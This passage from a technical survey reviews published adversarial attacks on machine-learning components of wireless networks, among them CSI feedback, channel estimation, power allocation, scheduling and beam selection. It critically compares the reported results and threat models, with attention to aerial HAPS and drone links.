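The phone calculates the checksum in step 5 after the encoder has finished, so a match means only that the 208 bits arrived as sent. If an attacker's signal distorts the pilots in step 1, the phone compresses a wrong estimate and attaches a correct checksum to it. The base station then receives every bit correctly but reconstructs the wrong channel. Encryption doesn't help, for the same reason it doesn't stop a dishonest user's false reports.

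Averaged over $N$ test channels, the NMSE of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{NMSE}=10\log_{10}\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|H_i-\hat H_i\|_F^2}{\|H_i\|_F^2}\right]\ \text{dB},$$

where $H_i$ is the true channel, $\hat H_i$ is the estimate, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squared magnitudes of all the entries. An estimate of zero everywhere scores exactly 0 dB, so by this measure a positive NMSE is worse than no estimate at all.

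NMSE can overstate the harm to the beam. If the decoder doubled every entry, the NMSE would be 0 dB, yet the beam would not change. Zhai and colleagues therefore also report the squared cosine similarity between the true channel $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$ on each subcarrier:

$$\frac{|h^{H}\hat h|^2}{\|h\|^2\,\|\hat h\|^2}.$$

This is the share of a perfect beam's received power that remains when the base station aims with $\hat h$ instead.

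### Attacks on the feedback link

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020) appear to have described the first attack on learned feedback in *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback*. They simulated CsiNet, an early encoder-decoder pair, with analog feedback, in which the phone transmits the encoder's output as signal amplitudes without rounding it to bits, so there is no checksum. The attacker adds one constant perturbation to this output on its way to the base station. To find the perturbation, they inserted an offset between the already trained encoder and decoder, then trained only the offset to increase the reconstruction error. They assumed the attacker knew both networks and knew the channel to the base station well enough to cancel its effect in advance.

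A perturbation with a thousandth of the power of the encoder's output (a PSR of −30 dB) raised the NMSE by 14.03 dB when CsiNet had been trained with noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. Training with stronger noise, at 10 dB, cut the increase to 8.94 dB. Noise of the same power as the perturbation barely changed the NMSE. The earlier linear example explains why such a gap is possible. The encoder's output had 512 real numbers, which would give an aligned perturbation a 27 dB advantage over noise.

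Versions of CsiNet that compressed the channel information more heavily were slightly more resistant to attack. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that the decoders in these versions relied more on what they had learned in training and less on the input.

Zhai and colleagues describe this work as an attack on the encoder's input, but the perturbation enters after the encoder. The difference matters because digital feedback blocks most attacks at that point. A weak perturbation rarely flips a bit that an error-correcting code protects, and a stronger one makes the checksum fail. Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On the adversarial robustness of AI-based CSI feedback systems*, found attacks on the link from encoder to decoder ineffective under the conditions they considered. Zhai and colleagues, largely the same group, cite this finding without describing those conditions. An attacker could still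 jam the feedback and leave the base station with an old estimate, which is a bigger problem when a drone is moving.

### Attacks on learned estimators

Some designs replace the formula in step 2 with a neural network. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021) attacked a network that jointly estimates the channel and detects the data, and found no earlier attack on such a network to compare with. It tested a fixed universal perturbation and a generator that produces many perturbations. The generator did only slightly more damage than the fixed perturbation to an undefended receiver.

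*Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation* (2022) tested white-box attacks on a convolutional estimator. PGD and two related methods succeeded about 90 percent of the time at high power, while the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 6 percent of the time. The paper concludes that such estimators are more robust against Carlini-Wagner. The low success rate is weak evidence that the estimators are secure, because Carlini-Wagner is designed to find the smallest perturbation rather than to cause the most damage.

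Two groups have tested such attacks on real radios. In *Undermining Deep Learning Based Channel Estimation via Adversarial Wireless Signal Fabrication*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a network of software-defined radios at 2.4 GHz, with two antennas at each end of the link, and attacked three learned estimators. The attacker knew the estimator but not the current signal, and had to synchronise only to the nearest symbol. It estimated its own path to the receiver from overheard acknowledgements and divided its waveform by that estimate. This is the channel inversion that Kim and colleagues simulated. A generator produced a different perturbation each time, distributed like Gaussian noise.

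The surroundings were static, so successive estimates should have agreed. Without an attack, 80 percent of the differences between estimates were below 0.01. Under attack, the differences exceeded 0.5 for all three estimators, and the receiver's statistical check detected the attack at most 8 percent of the time. This is good evidence that a perturbation can disrupt a learned estimator after travelling over a real path, but it doesn't show that the perturbation's calculated shape caused the disruption, because Hou and colleagues give neither its power nor a comparison with noise of equal power. The differences they measured between estimates also can't be converted into an NMSE.

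In *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared an adversarial attack with noise. They targeted FIRE, a system that avoids channel feedback in FDD networks by using a neural network to predict the downlink channel from the uplink channel that the base station measures. The attacker used one single-antenna software-defined radio, not synchronised with the network, to send a universal perturbation designed to tolerate phase and frequency offsets.

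The median signal-to-noise ratio of the predicted channel was 17.8 dB before the attack. The attack lowered it by 4.1 dB on average, and Gaussian noise lowered it by 2.1 dB. If this ratio is the inverse of the NMSE, the attack raised the NMSE from about −18 to −14 dB, so the error still had only about 4 percent of the channel's energy. An attacker using a substitute model did almost as well as one using the real model. The damage is far smaller than in the simulations, though the systems and power levels differ too much for a direct comparison. Liu, Xu and colleagues also had the attacker learn its own channel from the base station's transmissions, which isn't reliable on a live FDD network.

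### Injecting a signal into the pilots

Zhai and colleagues attack a system in which an ordinary formula estimates the channel and the learned parts come after it. An attacker with 32 antennas transmits during the pilot symbol, using at most 40 percent of the pilots' total transmitted energy (a transmit PSR of −4 dB). In this white-box attack, the attacker knows the encoder and decoder, the estimator's settings, the rounding rule and the pilots, but not the current channel between base station and phone. It knows only the statistics of its own channel to the phone.

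A neural network generates the waveform from random numbers and a learned template. During training, the simulation sends each waveform through a random attacker channel and then through steps 2 to 6. The network's parameters are then adjusted to increase the reconstruction error. Rounding to four levels has no useful gradient, so the gradient calculation treats that step as if it left the numbers unchanged. Once trained, the network can generate waveforms without further information about the phone or its channel.

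The table gives the results when the direct wave from attacker to phone carried ten times the power of the scattered waves. The rate is calculated from the reconstructed beam and excludes feedback overhead.

| Injected signal | NMSE at the phone (dB) | NMSE at the base station (dB) | Share of perfect beam power | Rate (bit/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22.75 | −10.83 | 0.921 | 3.290 |
| Gaussian noise | −16.30 | −10.31 | 0.911 | 3.277 |
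| Copy of the pilots | −21.52 | −10.79 | 0.920 | 3.289 |
| Noise aimed along the direct wave | −2.73 | −4.45 | 0.728 | 2.988 |
| Universal perturbation against the estimator | 5.63 | −1.82 | 0.570 | 2.662 |
| Universal perturbation against the whole chain | 2.89 | 0.62 | 0.480 | 2.421 |
| Generator against the whole chain | 2.80 | 0.84 | 0.485 | 2.429 |

The generator raised the reconstruction's NMSE, which is the error's energy divided by the channel's, from one twelfth to about 1.2. The beam lost about half its power at the phone, and the rate fell by 26 percent. The link still worked, because half of a perfect beam's power is far more than the 1/32 that a randomly aimed beam would deliver. An assessor who saw only the NMSE might wrongly expect an outage.

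Gaussian noise of equal transmitted energy barely changed the reconstruction, but this comparison overstates the attack's advantage. Noise that differs from antenna to antenna gets no array gain, while a signal aimed along the direct wave gets nearly all of it, about 15 dB by calculation. Noise aimed along the direct wave is a fairer control because it reached the phone with almost the same energy as the generator's waveform. This noise raised the NMSE to −4.45 dB, and the generator's waveform raised it a further 5.3 dB because of its shape.

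The perturbation was also large by the time it reached the phone. In the simulation, the attacker and the base station have the same average path gain, and the pilots get no array gain because only one antenna sends on each subcarrier. A transmit PSR of −4 dB therefore becomes roughly +11 dB at the phone, where the perturbation has more than ten times the energy of the pilots. The phone's received power would jump during the pilot symbol, which a receiver could check for.

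Attacks with more power caused larger but less predictable errors. At a transmit PSR of 0 dB, the NMSE averaged 4.64 dB over three training runs but varied widely between them. Retraining the encoder and decoder on attacked pilots reduced the error, as a later section describes.

### Why the worst estimate did not give the worst reconstruction

The perturbation designed against the estimator gave the phone's channel estimate an error of 3.7 times the channel's energy, the largest in the table. But the base station's reconstruction was more accurate than the phone's estimate, and more accurate than it was under either attack on the whole chain.

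The estimator is linear, so an added signal $q$ at the phone shifts the estimate by $Kq$, where $K$ is the estimator's fixed matrix. To get the largest shift, an attacker looks for the signal that $K$ amplifies most. The encoder then compresses the shifted estimate to 208 bits, discarding some information before it reaches the base station.

Suppose the estimate has two components and the encoder keeps only the first. A signal of unit energy can shift the first component by 2 or the second by 3. An attacker who wants to maximize the estimator's error shifts the second component, which gives an error energy of 9 at the phone and 0 at the base station. An attacker who wants to maximize the reconstruction error shifts the first, which gives an error energy of 4 at both. Real encoders don't keep one component intact and discard another completely, but the encoder under attack was trained on legitimate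 channels, so it probably preserves changes that resemble a real channel better than ones that don't.

Compression also masks small errors. Without an attack, the NMSE rises from −22.75 dB at the phone to −10.83 dB at the base station, so most of the normal error comes from compressing the channel estimate to 208 bits. Gaussian noise more than quadrupled the error at the phone but changed the error at the base station by only half a decibel. Measuring error only at the phone would therefore exaggerate some attacks and rank others wrongly. NMSE at the base station doesn't perfectly predict the loss in rate either. The universal perturbation against the whole chain cut the rate slightly more than the generator did, even though its NMSE was lower.

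### What line of sight gives the attacker

Zhai and colleagues then varied the attacker's own channel and how well the attacker knew it, keeping the transmit PSR at −4 dB. Each figure below is the NMSE at the base station, averaged over the same ten attacker channels for both kinds of attacker. The first figure differs slightly from the 0.84 dB above because this test set is smaller.

| Attacker's channel to the phone | Attacker knows only its statistics | Attacker knows it exactly |
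|---|---|---|
| Direct wave 10 times the scattered power | 0.82 dB | 1.27 dB |
| Direct wave 2.5 times the scattered power | −0.25 dB | 1.35 dB |
| No direct wave | −8.59 dB | 1.27 dB |

With a strong direct wave, exact knowledge of the channel hardly helped the attacker, because the direct wave was the same in every draw and the attacker could aim at it and shape the waveform in advance. Without a direct wave, there were only scattered paths, which changed from draw to draw. The attacker had no fixed direction to aim at, so the array gave no gain on average and the perturbation arrived about 15 dB weaker. The rate stayed at 3.223 bit/s/Hz. An attacker who knew the scattered paths exactly recovered the gain and cut the rate to 2.320 bit/s/Hz.

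The statistics didn't have to be accurate. At a transmit PSR of −2 dB, a generator trained for a direct wave 1.6 times as strong as the scattering still reached an NMSE of 2.04 dB when the ratio was actually 10, compared with 2.83 dB for one trained for the correct ratio. However, these "statistics" included the direct wave's direction and phase, which the simulation held fixed.

### From a ground cell to an aerial link

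An attacker benefits from line of sight to whichever device measures the pilots. Buildings often block the attacker's path to a phone at street level, even if the phone has a clear view of a HAPS. A drone that gets its backhaul from a HAPS is more exposed, because it measures the platform's pilots from a height where many ground attackers have a clear path to it. If a network uses one frequency band for both directions, the platform can measure pilots from the users instead, and attackers across the region have line of sight to the platform. This setup has no compressed feedback, and Zhai and colleagues did not simulate it.

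A 32-antenna array with half-wavelength spacing is 2.3 m long at 2 GHz, so it would fit on a van more easily than on a small drone. An attacker close to the target may not need an array. With a HAPS at 20 km, the signal from an attacker 1 km from the user has 26 dB less path loss than the platform's signal, which is more than the 15 dB the array provides. The phone in the simulation has one antenna and receives only the sum of the attacker's signals, so a single attacking antenna could deliver a signal of the same shape over a clear path. If the platform sent its pilots from one antenna at a time, they would also be weaker than in the earlier link budget because they would lack the gain of the full array.

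The simulation modelled a ground cell at 2 GHz with a static channel and no Doppler. Omitting Doppler matters little within one pilot symbol, since a platform approaching at 10 m/s shifts the phase by less than 2 degrees. Timing errors could matter more. Zhai and colleagues kept the attacker synchronised with the pilots, but at their sample rate a delay of one sample, or 20 m of extra path, rotates the phase by 360 degrees across the band. An attacker tracking a moving drone could easily be wrong by that much, and it is unknown how much damage the waveform would still do.

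The legitimate channel would also differ, because the simulation used a 3GPP model with many reflections and no direct path, whereas a HAPS link usually has a dominant direct wave. An encoder trained on HAPS channels would learn a narrower range of channel shapes. It might discard more of an attacker's signal, or it might respond more strongly to a false direct wave. Testing this would require retraining both networks on HAPS channels and optimising the attack again.

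An attacker would also need the encoder and decoder models. The encoder runs in every phone that supports it, so a determined attacker might extract a copy. The decoder stays in the operator's equipment, and Zhai and colleagues did not test an attacker who had to train a substitute for it.

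## Attacks on power allocation and scheduling

A base station uses its channel estimates to aim beams and to decide how much power each user gets and which user to serve next. When a trained model makes the power and scheduling decisions, an attacker can target it through the positions, channel gains or queue lengths it takes as input.

### From positions or gains to powers

Suppose a base station shares a power $P$ among users who each have their own subcarrier and so do not interfere. If $g_k$ is user $k$'s channel gain divided by the noise power, the split with the highest total rate solves

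$$\max_{p}\;\sum_k \log_2(1+g_k p_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k p_k\le P,\;\; p_k\ge 0 .$$

The exact answer is $p_k=\max(0,\,\mu-1/g_k)$, with $\mu$ set so that the powers add up to $P$. When users and cells interfere with one another, no such simple formula exists, and the base station must solve a harder problem each time the channels change. Researchers therefore solve many cases in advance and train a neural network to reproduce the answers. The network takes gains or user positions as input and outputs a list of powers.

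A power allocation model is a regression model, which outputs numbers instead of a label. A power of 6.4 W in place of 6.5 W does no harm, so counting wrong outputs, as one can with modulation labels, would be meaningless. Researchers have instead checked whether the powers add up to more than the transmitter's limit (an infeasible output) and measured the drop in data rate compared with the best allocation (the lost rate).

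The two measures can disagree completely. Take two users with gains of 1 and 0.25 per watt who share 10 W.

| Model's output for the two users | Total power | Total rate (bit/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 W and 3.5 W (the best split) | 10 W | 3.81 |
| 7.8 W and 4.2 W | 12 W, infeasible | 3.81 after scaling both powers back to a total of 10 W |
| 0.5 W and 9.5 W | 10 W | 2.34 |

The infeasible output does not reduce the rate if the base station scales it down, because it divides power between the users in the right proportions. The last output passes any check on total power but reduces the rate by 39 percent, because it gives nearly all the power to the user with the weaker channel.

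An attacker could get that last split from the exact formula only by making the stronger user's gain appear to be 0.077 instead of 1, an error of 11 dB. Understating the gain by 10 percent would move only 0.06 W from one user to the other. A small perturbation can therefore do serious damage through the power split only if it changes the trained network's output much more than it would change the exact solution.

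### Small shifts in user positions

Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation*, evaluated attacks by whether they produced infeasible outputs. They simulated four ground cells, each 250 m square with five users and a 100-antenna base station limited to 500 mW. The model took the coordinates of all 20 users and output the five powers for one cell, plus their sum. The attacker shifted every user's position slightly in the direction that raised the total power. As a control, the study applied shifts of the same size in random directions.

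The tests covered a small network with about 7,000 parameters, a large one with about 202,000, and two kinds of precoding, the rule for weighting the antennas' signals. Maximum-ratio precoding strengthens each user's signal, and M-MMSE precoding also suppresses interference. The table gives the percentage of outputs that exceeded the power limit. In the last four rows, the attacker calculated the shifts on the small network and applied them to the large one.

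| Precoding | Network attacked | Shift per user | Best attack | Random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-ratio | Small | 42 cm | 46 | 2 |
| Maximum-ratio | Small | 57 cm | 67 | 5 |
| Maximum-ratio | Large | 28 cm | 85 | 9 |
| M-MMSE | Small | 28 cm | 63 | 7 |
| M-MMSE | Large | 28 cm | 90 | 8 |
| Maximum-ratio | Large, through the small one | 28 cm | 25 | 9 |
| Maximum-ratio | Large, through the small one | 57 cm | 59 | 22 |
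| M-MMSE | Large, through the small one | 28 cm | 9 | 9 |
| M-MMSE | Large, through the small one | 57 cm | 13 | 14 |

The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 86 percent, but its results section reports 90 percent. Either way, the random control shows that the direction of the shifts caused most of the failures. The large network was designed to reproduce the best allocations more accurately, but it was easier to attack. Without access to the victim's network, the attack still worked under maximum-ratio precoding but did no better than chance under M-MMSE.

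These percentages are a poor measure of the effect on service, because a total of 501 mW counts the same as one of 900 mW. They also depend on how close the normal output is to the limit. Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation*, note that the M-MMSE networks produce totals nearer to the 500 mW limit, so a smaller perturbation puts them over it. They suggest scaling the powers back but did not test this. Neither paper reports how much users' data rates fell.

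Ordinary positioning errors would also be a problem for these networks, so an operator would need to check total power even without an attack. Random shifts of only 57 cm pushed the large network over the limit in 22 percent of cases under maximum-ratio precoding, and a phone's satellite fix is often wrong by several metres.

Manoj and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew all 20 positions and could alter each of them, for example by spoofing satellite navigation signals. Millán Santos and colleagues removed the need to know the positions by applying Sadeghi and Larsson's method to the gradients for 1,500 training inputs. They tested the resulting universal perturbation with position shifts from 14 cm to 1.4 m. It made as many as 60 percent of outputs infeasible when the attacker had the victim's network, and as many as 40 percent when the attacker used a different one (the black-box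 case). The black-box attacker still had samples from the victim's training data, and both attacks required changing every user's reported position.

### False channel gains

*Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning Based Power Control in Wireless Communications* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that takes the channel gains of three users on four subcarriers and aims to maximize the lowest user rate. Its last layer produces shares that add up to 1, and the base station multiplies them by the available power. The outputs are therefore always feasible, so an attack can only lower the rate.

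The attacker either disturbs the pilot signals, so that phones measure the wrong channel gains, or is a user who reports false gains. Kim and colleagues limited the total change to a percentage of the sum of the attacked user's gains. One version of the attack calculates how strongly each gain affects the user's data rate, then uses the entire allowed change to lower the gains that affect it most.

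Without an attack, the model achieved 94.45 percent of the best possible minimum rate. Changing one user's gains by 10 percent in total reduced this to 87.77 percent. The attacker did not need precise information. The result was 87.84 percent when the attacker's knowledge of the gains was wrong by up to 20 percent, and 88.67 percent when the change it caused was off by up to 20 percent.

This drop is modest compared with the effect of ordinary design choices. The same network trained with a standard loss function, the mean absolute error, reached only 85.86 percent without an attacker. With 20 subcarriers instead of four, even the better loss function gave 83.73 percent. Attacks on all three users did more damage than attacks on one. But a dishonest user can falsify only its own report, so attacking all three requires interference at every phone or control of several phones.

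Part of the loss would also occur without the neural network, because the simulated base station uses the reported gains to choose each user's data rate as well as its power. In the two-user example, understating the stronger gain by 10 percent lowers the total rate by 3.4 percent even with the exact formula, almost entirely because the base station sends that user data more slowly than its channel allows. Overstating the gain by 10 percent lowers the total rate by more than three quarters, because the base station sends faster than the channel can carry and, under Kim and colleagues' rule, the user then receives nothing. Real networks retransmit and slow down after failed packets, so they would recover some of this loss.

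Kim and colleagues compared their attacks with scaling down all the inputs, which did much less damage. They did not compare the attacks with random errors of the same size, or with the effect of the same false gains on a conventional optimiser. Without both comparisons, an assessor cannot tell how much of the loss came from using a trained model.

### When each decision changes the next input

A controller trained by reinforcement learning is called a policy. It takes an observation of the network and chooses an action, such as which users to serve. If $\pi$ is the policy, $o_t$ the true observation at time $t$ and $\delta_t$ the attacker's change, then

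$$a_t=\pi(o_t+\delta_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim \Pr(\,\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The false observation changes the action $a_t$, which changes the network's next state $s_{t+1}$ and therefore what the controller observes next. Suppose a false report makes a user's queue look empty. The scheduler skips that user, and the real queue grows. If the next report is accurate, the scheduler may give the user extra service because the queue is long, which shortens it again. But the queue may also be longer than any in the training data, which makes the policy's output unreliable. Perturbing single recorded observations misses both effects, so a test has to run the controller and the network together over many steps.

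An outsider can exploit the loop without access to the model by learning to predict the policy's choices. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, simulated two links that chose among four channels and five power levels. A jammer with the same maximum power as the users could block two channels at a time. It alternated between jamming at full power and listening to the rates that the receivers reported, and learned from those rates which channels the links would choose next. Learning this took 20,000 time slots, less than 5 percent of the time the links' own policy had taken to train. The jammer then did nearly as much damage as one that always picked the right channels, and far more than one that picked at random.

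An attacker can also interfere with the training of a controller that keeps learning after deployment. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that divides radio resources between services. The attacker cannot read the agent's reward, but it can lower it by jamming chosen transmissions so that phones report failures. The agent then learns to misjudge its own decisions. The attacker trains its own agent to choose what to jam, based on which resources it observes the base station using.

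### A scheduler misled by its users

A base station with several antennas can serve several users on the same frequency at once if their channels differ enough. Finding the best group is slow when there are many users, so researchers have trained policies to do it. In *FGGM*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2025) attacked a trained scheduler with false channel reports. In each 1 ms slot, the scheduler selected up to four users based on each user's channel, current rate and average rate so far.

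The attackers are ordinary subscribers who cooperate and have a copy of the trained policy. They do not know the honest users' channels, but they can estimate the usual range from the mean and standard deviation of the training observations, which the policy stores to rescale its inputs. They then use a technique from neural network verification that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. They adjust the false channels they report until the upper limit on the score of any group containing an honest user is as low as possible. They calculate one set of false channels at the start and keep reporting it.

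With eight users, four of them malicious, the data rate of the worst-served honest user fell from 88.5 to 26.6 MB/s, the 70 percent loss reported in the paper's abstract. An attack based on PGD, which tried sampled channels instead of calculating limits, reduced it to 52.3 MB/s. With 16 users, eight of them malicious, the loss was 46 percent. The results section shows that a single attacker among 16 users lowered the rate by 9.5 percent more than random false reports did. The introduction incorrectly gives this figure as the total loss caused by one attacker.

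When four of the eight users reported random channels, the scheduler did no better than one that picked users at random. With eight attackers among 16 users, calculated reports cut the worst rate among honest users to half of what it was with random reports. In that test, the attack did not change the distribution of the proportional fairness score, which the scheduler is trained to maximise, so an operator who monitored only that score could miss the attack.

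The attack is easiest where phones send explicit channel reports. Le and colleagues instead simulated a network in which the base station measures the channel from a reference signal sent by the phone, and they assumed that attackers could adjust this signal to produce the required false measurement. But at each frequency, a phone with one antenna can only multiply the channel measured at all the base station's antennas by the same factor. This leaves the relative strengths and phases between those antennas unchanged, so several attackers would have to transmit together, with accurate timing and knowledge of their own channels. The simulation covered only 500 slots, or half a second, with users moving at 2.8 m/s.

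### Controllers in open radio access networks

Open RAN also lets software from outside suppliers control the base stations through a shared controller. In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues attacked one such application, which uses reinforcement learning to assign blocks of spectrum. They simulated four base stations and 40 users divided among three services, with a model trained on data from 89 hours of experiments on a network emulator. They report that their "policy infiltration attack" lowered user data rates by up to 40 percent and packet delivery by 77.74 percent.

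| Measure | No attack | FGSM | Policy infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of video users (Mbit/s) | 3.39 | 3.01 | 2.36 |
| Rate of sensor users (Mbit/s) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Rate of low-delay users (Mbit/s) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Packet delivery (percent) | 82.58 | 82.01 | 22.26 |
| Successful block allocations | 52,511 | 40,834 | 9,473 |

The 40 percent loss applies only to the low-delay users, whose rate fell from 0.05 to 0.03 Mbit/s. Because these rates are rounded so coarsely, the real loss could be anywhere between about 22 and 55 percent. Video users lost about 30 percent. The packet figure is 100 minus 22.26, which would be the drop only if delivery had been perfect before the attack. Delivery actually fell from 82.58 percent to 22.26 percent, a relative drop of 73 percent. The paper defines delivery as the share of attempted block allocations that succeeded, so this is not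 a direct count of lost data packets.

Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) extend the work to connected vehicles in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks Against DRL-Based Resource Allocation in Intelligent O-RAN for V2X*. They repeat the rate and delivery figures, so these do not count as a second experiment, and add that the attack increased delay by up to 2.5 ms. PGD did less damage in their comparison. This is odd, because the printed procedure for policy infiltration takes repeated gradient-sign steps and clips the result to a fixed range, as PGD does. Neither paper includes random changes of equal size as a control.

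The threat model is also unclear. The longer paper calls its attacks "white-box or semi-white block" in one place and black-box in another. It lists compromised phones, false radio signals and an unencrypted interface as possible entry points, but its FGSM and PGD procedures alter every user's channel data. An attacker with access to the controller's stored data could do that, but a single compromised phone could not.

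### Aerial controllers

No one seems to have published an attack on a model that allocates power for a HAPS or positions a drone base station. Svistunov and colleagues list power control and the positioning of HAPS and drones among the uses of reinforcement learning, but the open problems they name are mismatched channel or traffic models and the gap between simulation and reality. They mention adversarial robustness only for learning distributed across ground stations, HAPS and satellites.

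The closest case concerns satellites that point a few beams at many cells in turn, according to demand. *JANUS* (2026) describes an attack that manipulates the traffic demand, so that the scheduler works as designed but sends capacity to the wrong cells. According to the paper, the attack applies equally to learned schedulers and to ones that rank cells by demand. An assessor of a HAPS should therefore run the same false reports through a conventional scheduler, since replacing the trained model may not solve the problem.

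A wrong decision on a HAPS affects a much larger area. If six cells, the number on SoftBank's 2025 payload, equally shared a service area of 50 km radius, each would cover about 1,300 km², or 20,000 times the area of a cell in Manoj and colleagues' simulation. Whether a large cell is easier to attack depends on how many users are active. The 70 percent loss required half of the competing users to be malicious. Reaching that share would take many phones in a busy cell, but perhaps only a handful at night in a thinly populated area.

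A ground mast that transmits with more power than necessary only wastes electricity, but a solar platform also drains the battery that keeps it flying until morning. Hjaiji and colleagues give a payload power of 300 to 1,000 W for the British aircraft PHASA-35. A payload that uses 300 W through a 12-hour night needs 3.6 kWh. If false reports keep it at 400 W, the same energy lasts nine hours. The platform would probably switch off part of its payload before it endangered the flight, so users would lose service towards the end of the night. Until then, they might notice nothing or even get better service. Tests of a HAPS allocator should therefore measure energy use over a full day as well as data rate. A limit on instantaneous power alone would not prevent this attack.

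When the controller also moves the aircraft, its mistakes last longer. A scheduler can correct a bad power split in the next millisecond, but a drone base station drawn 500 m away by false positions needs 25 seconds to return at 20 m/s. If the drone started 100 m directly above its users, this move would raise the free-space path loss to them by 14 dB. Moving a HAPS 5 km from overhead hardly changes the path loss, but flying there and back against the wind uses energy.

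Researchers already propose such placement models. *Analysis of Integrated Communication and Sensing in Cylindrical Aerial Corridors* (2026) trains a network to choose a near-optimal location for a base-station drone from the positions of the drones it serves. *Fast Surrogate Learning for Multi-Objective UAV Placement in Motorway Intelligent Transportation System* (2026) found that learned placement tolerates random position errors of up to 5 m, but warns that larger errors or delayed data could lead to unsafe placements. Tolerance of random errors is weak evidence of safety under attack, because when Manoj and colleagues' attacker knew the network, calculated shifts caused far more failures than random ones of the same size.

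How far a dishonest user could move a drone depends on the placement rule. If the drone flew to the average position of 20 users, one user would have to misreport its position by 10 km to move the drone 500 m, and a basic range check would catch that. Ten users misreporting in the same direction would need only 1 km each. A trained model could be more or less sensitive than an average, so its sensitivity would have to be measured.

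The available evidence on moving drones concerns learned obstacle avoidance. In simulation, the attack in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cut the share of completed courses from 97 to 35 percent, while spoofed obstacles in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) mainly made the route longer. A longer route leaves a small drone base station with half an hour of battery less time to serve users.

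## Attacks on beam selection

A base station with narrow beams has to find the one that points at a user before it can serve them. If a trained model chooses the beam, an attacker may be able to make it choose the wrong one by falsifying the signal measurements, camera images or position reports that the model relies on.

### From a full sweep to a prediction

At millimetre-wave frequencies, from about 28 GHz upwards, signals weaken so quickly with distance that base stations concentrate their power in narrow beams. In a conventional sweep, the base station sends a pilot signal on each beam in its codebook in turn, and the phone reports which arrived strongest. A 5G sweep of 64 beams takes 5 ms, according to *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026), so 128 beams would take 10 ms.

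A learned predictor needs only some of those measurements. The signal strengths on a few beams form a pattern that depends on the user's direction, and a network trained on many positions learns which beam suits each pattern. Khan and colleagues' model uses 13 measurements to choose among 128 beams. This cuts the sweep time by 90 percent, to 1 ms, but the network needs another 2.8 ms to calculate its answer, so the whole process takes about 60 percent less time.

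### The cost of a wrong beam

Consider 64 antennas in a line, half a wavelength apart, with 64 orthogonal beams, which means that the peak of each beam falls in a null of every other. If a user is $\Delta$ beam spacings from the centre of a beam, the gain of that beam relative to its peak is

$$G(\Delta)=\left[\frac{\sin(\pi\Delta)}{64\,\sin(\pi\Delta/64)}\right]^2 .$$

| User's position | Best beam | Adjacent beam | Next beam out |
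|---|---|---|---|
| At the centre of a beam | 0 dB | Null | Null |
| Midway between two beams | −3.9 dB | −3.9 dB | −13.5 dB |

A user at the centre of a beam loses almost the whole signal if the system selects the adjacent beam by mistake, though scattering and small errors in the array leave some of it. A user midway between two beams gets an equally strong signal from either, and selecting the next beam beyond them weakens it by 9.6 dB.

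Choosing an adjacent beam loses less power when the codebook's beams overlap. Khan and colleagues use 32 antennas and 128 beams, so the next beam is only a quarter of an orthogonal spacing away, and choosing it loses 0.9 dB. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues, 2026) predicts beams for road vehicles with 16 antennas and 64 beams. Its best model picked exactly the right beam only half the time, yet its choices delivered about 98 percent of the best beam's power, partly because the beams overlap. Reporting only accuracy can therefore make an attack look much more damaging than it is.

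When a HAPS at 20 km has the 64-antenna array facing down, adjacent beams land about 625 m apart directly below the platform. For a user 50 km from the point below the platform, the next beam inwards lands about 9 km closer to that point. A platform drifting at 10 m/s takes a minute to move the beams below it by one spacing, but a tilt of 1.8 degrees moves them just as far. A drone flying at 20 m/s, 100 m above the same array on the ground, crosses a beam every 0.16 seconds as it passes overhead, so its link needs new predictions far more often than the HAPS link.

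### Attacks on measured signal strengths

Two studies from 2021 introduced the main kinds of attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) simulated a base station with 100 antennas and 24 beams in a line-of-sight cell 50 m square. A neural network used the phone's measurements of 12 beams to predict the best of the 24. The attacker knew the network and the exact signal strengths. It calculated one gradient and searched along it for the smallest change that made the network choose a different beam.

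At a PSR between −40 and −20 dB, measured against the received strengths, this attack lowered accuracy much more than Gaussian or uniform noise did. At higher PSRs, the noise lowered accuracy by a similar amount. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give the numbers. Because the second-best beam may serve a user almost as well as the best, Kim and colleagues also designed an attack that tries to make the network select the worst beam, then the second worst, and so on. It worked better when the attacker knew the true ranking of the beams than when the attacker inferred it from the network's scores.

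The simulation added the perturbation to stored signal strengths and did not model the attacker's channel, although the paper calls this an over-the-air attack. The omission matters because signal strength is measured as power, which an unsynchronised signal can only raise on average, while a calculated perturbation usually has to lower some strengths as well. To raise one measurement by 10 percent, an unsynchronised attacker needs a tenth of the pilot's received power (−10 dB). An attacker in phase with the pilot needs only about −26 dB, and one in opposite phase could lower the measurement by 10 percent with about the same power. Synchronised or not, the attacker also has to change its signal for each beam, every 0.08 ms at the 5G rate.

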